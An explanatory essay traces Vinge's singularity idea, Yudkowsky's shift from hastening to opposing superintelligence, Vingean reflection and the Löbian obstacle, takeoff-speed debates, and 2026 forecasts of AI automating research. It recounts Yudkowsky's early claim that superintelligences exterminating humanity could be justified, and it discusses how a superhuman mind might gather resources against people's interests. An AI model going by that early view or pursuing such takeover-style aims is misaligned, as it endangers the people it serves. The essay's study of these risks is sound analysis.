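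Vinge did not settle on it permanently either. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban published a 2008 interview in which Vinge said he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which outsiders cannot see. Vinge added that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

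### Yudkowsky changes sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI still in his teens, was the most enthusiastic of the thirteen. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), an email to the Extropians, he had announced an essay on the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. It gave an interim meaning of life: to reach the singularity as fast as possible. In his 1998 comment, he wrote that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life the moment he read *True Names*, Vinge's hacker novella. He also warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity.

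Yudkowsky argued that although he could not work out the ultimate good himself, superintelligent beings would be better at working it out, more likely to be moved by it and better equipped to bring it about. He concluded that creating them was a good goal in the meantime. He thought they would also find any rational objection to the plan, and that even if they exterminated humanity, their reasons would be so compelling that anyone with their intelligence would agree. He noted that the argument assumed moral questions have true answers, and wrote that if morality was arbitrary, he could be "suicidally wrong".

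The argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that superhuman minds are incomprehensible. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, an email to Hanson that September, Yudkowsky described his conception of the Singularity as an instance of Vinge's, including its unknowability. Yet he was confident that minds he could not understand would do what was right.

Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and took this as a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies had made both claims about their own goals, whether or not the claims were true. He added that both are sometimes true, so people should watch events and compare them with the scenarios they had imagined.

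In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that aimed to create a friendly, self-improving AI. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* already treated benevolence as something for designers to build in, and discussed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. But he dates his real change of mind later. He described it in a series of blog posts in 2008, where he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997".

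Eliezer1997 believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traces the mistake to an unexamined assumption that "right" means "compelling to every possible mind". He calls this a mysterious view of morality in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he writes that his folly broke when he first understood, in full generality, the idea of an optimisation process, which is roughly one that steers the world toward some set of outcomes. Such a process can steer very well toward a bad outcome, so great intelligence alone does not guarantee good values. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at his 1997 proposals in late 2002 and saw what was wrong with them. He admits that he is unsure of the order of these events and that people who were there have corrected his memory.

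Yudkowsky now wants to prevent the singularity, which he once wanted to hurry. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes his 2023 piece in *Time*, which called for a moratorium that states would enforce by military action if necessary, such as an airstrike on a rogue data centre. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI. He has thus abandoned both of the beliefs that worried Vinge when held together. He no longer expects the singularity to be good, and calling for a moratorium makes sense only if people can at least delay it.

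### Three meanings of one word

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the different ideas people were calling the "singularity" into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of the future. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely. |
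| Event horizon | Vinge | Minds more intelligent than humans will make the future different in kind. | Only someone equally intelligent could predict what those minds will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to increase it further. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence. |

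The core claims support one another, but their strong versions conflict. Suppose someone predicts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. They are predicting what superhuman minds will invent, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. And if superhuman minds are absolutely unpredictable, no one can forecast an intelligence explosion either, since that is also a prediction about them.

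Vinge drew on all three schools. He avoided the first conflict by using the hardware trend only for dates, but he also expected a runaway afterwards, so he was never wholly consistent about whether the future beyond the Singularity could be known. Yudkowsky identified the event horizon as the original meaning of "Singularity" and complained that people mixed the three schools together.

People in the movement that grew up around the word "singularity" took different things from Vinge. The Extropians debated the singularity, although their FAQ once defined it without mentioning superhuman minds, as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept Vinge's focus on such minds and tried to work out how to make them safe. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took mainly the name,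 which he used for a period around 2045 when technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky's later work offers a way to predict something about the future beyond the Singularity. Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote much of the material on AI, uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for what people can reasonably believe about a mind more intelligent than their own. They become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the results.

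Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If its programmers could have predicted all its moves, they could have made those moves themselves and played just as well. By building a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict all its moves. But they still knew that it would play to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would.

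To see why these are different kinds of knowledge, suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5 per cent chance. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your odds on the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. You therefore know something about Deep Blue that your odds on its moves leave out.

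If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably bad, and you expect to win sooner. Deep Blue picks a move only if it rates that move above every alternative, including the one you thought best. If its choice surprises you, it has probably found something you missed, and you expect to lose sooner. Deep Blue can surprise you this way only because you can't work out all the consequences of your own beliefs. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could follow every possible game to its end.

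One reader of *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. This is true but would take impractically long, so the principle applies to people with limited time and no machine to help them. The principle fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves.

A greater difficulty is that Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal, but people may not know the goal of a superhuman mind. Arbital gives a partial answer. If people found a vast alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that the cables carried power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, they might predict that a superhuman mind would gather energy, because energy is useful for so many goals, but whether that would be good for people would still depend on the mind's goal.

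The title of the 2025 book is a forecast of this type, since it states the result without the steps that lead to it. Its strength depends on the argument that the machine's goals will be bad for people. The chess argument cannot establish this, but it does show that people can sometimes make confident forecasts about minds whose reasoning they cannot follow.

### Trusting a more intelligent successor

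A machine that designs a better machine faces the same uncertainty. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", their term for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The agent cannot check what its successor will do in every situation, because it would then already be as intelligent as the successor. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a military drone with an artificial general commanding a whole war. Engineers might verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but they could not list in advance the strategies that would make the general useful.

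People do something like this all the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of someone who plans a driving route through an unfamiliar city but not each step, and trusts their future self to work out the rest. Standard decision theory cannot describe this well because it assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its successor will act optimally, it also knows exactly what the successor will do.

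Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. Suppose an agent accepts only what it can prove in a logical system *T*, and wants to approve a successor that also uses *T*. It wants to be sure that whatever the successor proves is true. So *T* must prove, for every statement *P*, "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". But Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves this sentence for some *P*, then *T* also proves *P*. Let *P* be 0 = 1. Then *T* proves that 0 = 1, so *T* is inconsistent, and its proofs can't justify approving the successor. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

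Trust without proof avoids the contradiction but can fail in another way. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It trusts itself to press the button tomorrow, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

*Embedded Agency* reported solutions only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any plan above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid it. More recently, Amin argued in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a system that can rewrite itself should have to supply a proof with each modification, so that people can still establish its properties as it changes.

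MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, but treated proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Proofs can also guarantee only properties that someone has stated precisely. *Embedded Agency* concedes that nobody yet knows exactly what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious.

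## How fast it would come, and how the forecast stands in 2026

If a machine can design a better successor, the warning people get depends on how long each round of design takes. Vinge described two possible speeds in a September 2005 talk. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might never agree on exactly when it began or ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and would come without obvious warning, like an avalanche or an earthquake. Vinge found many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one, but he usually thought the hard one more likely.

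### The case for a hard takeoff

In the 1993 paper, Vinge argued that an intellectual runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He imagined the surprised researchers protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He described the scenario in more detail in a 2008 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes at length. In this version, a research group tries variations on its theory until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours.

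Vinge based this on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and on his analogy with the rise of humans.

Neither the Slammer worm nor the rise of humans is an example of intelligence improving within hours. Slammer copied itself very quickly onto existing machines but did not improve as it spread, and the rise of humans took many thousands of years. The laboratory scenario is most plausible if computers are already much more powerful than necessary when somebody finds the right program, because the new mind could then run very fast or in many copies at once. Vinge expected something like this, since he thought the software would arrive only after the hardware had overtaken the brain.

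### When improvements get harder

Robin Hanson questioned the idea of runaway intelligence growth in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He wrote that some people picture an engineer repeatedly redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter. They assume that a smarter engineer works faster and that each 1 per cent gain is as hard to find as the last. Under those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

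If the first gain takes 10 days and later gains are equally hard, the second takes 10/1.01 days, the third 10/1.01² days, and so on. The total is 10 ÷ (1 − 1/1.01) = 1,010 days, so infinitely many gains fit into less than three years.

If each gain is 1 per cent harder than the last, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added speed, so every gain takes 10 days and growth is only exponential. If each gain is 2 per cent harder, each takes about 1 per cent longer than the last, and growth slows to roughly linear.

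| Difficulty of each new gain | First doubling of intelligence | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | about 500 days | about 250 days | about 125 days |
| 1 per cent harder | about 700 days | about 700 days | about 700 days |
| 2 per cent harder | about 1,000 days | about 2,000 days | about 3,900 days |

So a very small change in how quickly the problems get harder decides whether an explosion happens. Hanson thought the problems would get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but the rise did not accelerate. Computers made chip engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chip design got harder too.

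The chip example is the most relevant because computers that help design better computers are an early form of Vinge's runaway. But people still did part of that work, and because they did not get much faster, they limited the speed of the whole process. We may therefore not be able to predict from the chip industry's record what will happen once machines do all the work.

Hanson also argued that a single improvement in intelligence makes some kinds of production cheaper, which causes one jump in output but need not make growth any faster afterwards.

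Max More, a leading Extropian, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would quickly build something much better, because human cognitive scientists already have human-level minds and have not done so. A faster mind might also fail without better ideas about intelligence.

More also thought institutions would slow everything down, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would need money, experimental results and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains appeared, because they first had to reorganise how they worked.

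This second objection is mostly about what happens after a superhuman mind exists. By Vinge's definition, the singularity could happen in an afternoon and still take years to show up in the economy. That delay would be very valuable if people could use it to respond. In his reply, Vinge said a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

### From bets to plans

On 15 September 1998, Vinge ranked the possibilities in a message to the Extropians' email list, while noting that betting on them was "really foolish":

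1. A very hard takeoff through fine-grained distributed systems, meaning vast numbers of small networked processors, many of them built into everyday objects.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification (IA), tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its machines as a single organism.

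Vinge expected Metaman to have a very gentle takeoff. At a 1982 AI conference, an audience member told him that this version of the Singularity had already happened centuries ago.

The two outcomes he considered most likely were very different, which suggests that he was much less certain than his famous opening forecast sounds. He also left conventional AI out of the ranking, although he said in the same message that it had a high possibility of a hard takeoff. That omission now looks like the ranking's biggest mistake, because AI models running in large data centres have advanced much further towards superhuman intelligence than networks of tiny processors have.

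By 2005 Vinge was asking how people could make a soft takeoff more likely, and in his Accelerating Change talk he proposed public research on IA. This research might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up with events near the runaway and give them some control. His friend Mike Gannis objected that a machine designed from scratch might be less violent than an enhanced human, a point Vinge had already noted in 1993.

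Vinge accepted that this was a real danger. He thought nobody could ban secret military research on IA, so it was better to encourage public research alongside it. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, because humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. Sharing the benefits widely helps against a small enhanced elite, but it does less about violent instincts, which everyone shares.

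In a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept his dates for the singularity but changed his favourite analogy for it. He had long compared it to the rise of humans among the animals, but now he thought it might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared fairly suddenly about half a billion years ago. The Cambrian explosion took millions of years, and he thought the coming era could see as much change in decades. In the new analogy, several paths to superhuman intelligence succeed together and produce many kinds of mind instead of one dominant species, unless the first to arrive block the rest.

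He hoped that people, with some early enhancements, could be among those first movers. He also suggested that machines would have a reason to keep ordinary humans around, since disasters can happen to any being and humans are "the all-purpose backup". That would justify keeping some humans somewhere, but it gives the machines little reason to treat them well, and it no longer applies if the machines can make a better backup.

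Two years later, in his Singularity Summit talk *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) gave humans plus the internet a good chance of being the first superhuman mind. He joked that the world already had seven billion "machines" that could pass the Turing test, and that hundreds of millions of them were online. Volunteers had finished one data-analysis project in 100 hours, when its organisers had expected it to take about a year. He thought such a first mover could safely guide the others because it was so human. When a listener asked how this would work in practice, he half-jokingly replied that answering would take something as smart as the group mind.

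### How it might never happen

Vinge's preferred explanation for a future without a singularity was a half-joking law he named "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. He introduced it in 1998 by imagining an analyst in 2050 who has to explain why the singularity was obviously impossible. The analyst looks back on a series of huge systems that failed whenever their designers tried to exceed the limit. Vinge did not claim the law was true, and he admitted he had given no way to measure how effective software is.

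If hardware kept growing exponentially, the law would only delay a singularity, not prevent it. Progress would end only if hardware stalled as well.

Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) explained how software failures could slow hardware progress. In this scenario, software projects that try to use the new hardware fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then stop buying more powerful computers, and manufacturers slow their improvements even though further improvement is physically possible. Research in materials science, which needs better computers, also stagnates. People call these years the "Age of Failed Dreams". Vinge imagined elderly nerds in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the singularity is.

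Vinge did not find this future especially safe. In one version, the world returned to a Cold War nuclear standoff that could destroy civilisation. Another was a golden age like Stent's, with high living standards. He thought a third, in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, was more plausible than the golden age. He therefore thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were humanity's best hope for long-term survival.

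His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place thousands of years after such a stall. In a talk to the USENIX computing conference, Vinge (2005) used it to illustrate a future he called "Legacy Software Forever", where programmers must either search through ancient code or rewrite what already exists. In the novel, software archaeologists are among the most important people in any civilisation. One society makes up for its weak automation by infecting people with a virus that turns them into obsessive specialists, whom it uses as components of its computer systems.

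### *Rainbows End* and the real 2025

*Rainbows End* (2006) is Vinge's most detailed picture of the approach to the singularity. The novel is set in San Diego in 2025. Robert Gu, a famous and unpleasant poet, recovers from Alzheimer's disease and must return to school to learn how the world now works. People wear computers in their clothes, and only stragglers still use laptops. Contact lenses overlay digital images on their surroundings. They send one another silent messages, and large groups of users build and share whole imaginary versions of the city.

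Robert and his granddaughter get caught up in a plot involving mind control and the intelligence services of India, Europe and Japan. The intelligence officers deal with a brilliant hacker who appears to them as a rabbit. Vinge leaves open whether Rabbit is an AI. In his 2007 talk, he suggested that the book might illustrate a world with no singularity, depending on how readers interpret its "incipiently transhuman players".

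As in the novel, people in the real 2025 conducted much of their lives through networks, including work with strangers they never met. Their equipment was different. Smart glasses were on sale, but most people still used phones and laptops, and ordinary objects did not describe themselves to passers-by. Doctors also could not reverse Alzheimer's disease, as they can in the novel.

The largest difference was AI. In the novel, spies struggle to identify a possible machine mind whose existence is secret, whereas in 2025 hundreds of millions of people were openly talking to chatbots. Vinge was too optimistic about wearable computers and medicine, and he didn't foresee that the most important step towards the singularity would be a popular consumer product.

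### The warning signs in late 2026

Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was approaching. One was lasting technological unemployment, which he distinguished in his 1998 replies from jobs moving to new sectors. This has not appeared in the overall American figures, where the unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026.

The unemployment rate is a limited test because it does not count people who have stopped looking for work, and it can stay low while people move into worse jobs. If More was right about institutions, it may also respond late. In a fast takeoff, superhuman AI could arrive before many employers had reorganised around the previous model.

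Vinge thought a change in how people make software would be a better sign. If programmers kept designing systems step by step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to use less predictable, biological methods for the most powerful machines, the singularity was probably coming. He thought that ten or fifteen years after 1998, people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. In the USENIX talk, he listed evolution, embryology and teaching as possible models for programming, and expected the results to waste far more computing power than programmers did in 2005.

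This sign has clearly appeared. Developers of modern AI models choose a network's structure and a training method, and training then sets billions of numerical values that nobody wrote by hand. The developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. Neural networks began to win major image recognition contests in 2012, at about the time Vinge suggested the change would come. But conventional software engineering has not ended, and AI models now do a great deal of it.

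Vinge's other sign was that the best research groups would no longer have a crippling shortage of scientists and engineers. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been under 1 per cent in February.

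The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision, so the exact figure is less informative than the rise. The estimate measures who leads the work, not how much faster it goes.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an evaluation group, thought Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A speedup of that size requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which more productive staff do not supply.

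Such a speed-up would fit both the early stage of the scenario in the table's first row and Hanson's single jump. To tell them apart, people need to see whether the rate keeps rising as AI takes over more of the research.

The AI Futures Project expects it to. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. In the November update, after METR's report, every author forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts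 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's work is automated gave late 2027 for the superhuman researcher, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their main model, adjusted to match the estimated speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well but are not independent, since they draw heavily on information from one company. The group also warned that its quickly written analysis might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

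The economist John Quiggin is much more sceptical. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he asks whether demand for computing will grow as fast as its price falls. If people buy about 11 per cent more when the price falls by 10 per cent, their total spending does not change, and the industry's share of the economy stays roughly constant, as he says it has for decades. For AI to take over the economy, demand has to grow faster than that.

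In late November, Quiggin thought it a bit more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, though he said nobody could tell for sure. His argument is close to Vinge's account of failure, in which weak demand for hardware was a symptom of the Age of Failed Dreams. But demand can weaken for other reasons, including slow institutions. AI that outperforms experts in a laboratory would also meet Vinge's definition before it changed the economy.

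### The 2023 and 2030 dates

Vinge's thirty-year forecast was wrong. He wrote that he believed superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years, but by the end of 2023 no mind surpassed humans in every intellectual and creative respect, and the human era had not ended. In his paper's opening sentence, he predicted only the "technological means" to create such intelligence. Somebody could defend that narrower claim by arguing that the computers of 2023 were already powerful enough and lacked only the right program.

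The 2030 date has not yet passed. Vinge repeated it in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), in a forecast that assumed no catastrophe would intervene. In the same issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the singularity would be "a period, not an event", and strongly suspected that truly human-like AI would not arrive before 2030.

So far, Brooks has been closer on how the Singularity would arrive. AI has improved in public view over several years, and companies publish estimates of how much of their own research it performs. This looks much more like the start of a soft takeoff than a surprise in a laboratory. The last stage could still be very fast, and the jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months gives some reason to expect that.

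Vinge now has a good chance of being right about the date, though his standard is demanding. In 2012 he still thought that a robot able to clean a bachelor's unprepared bathroom would come very close to the singularity, and success in mathematics and coding does not show that a machine could do that. But the AI Futures Project forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which comes close to his definition, at least for intellectual work. Such AI could arrive two or three years later than forecast and still meet his deadline.
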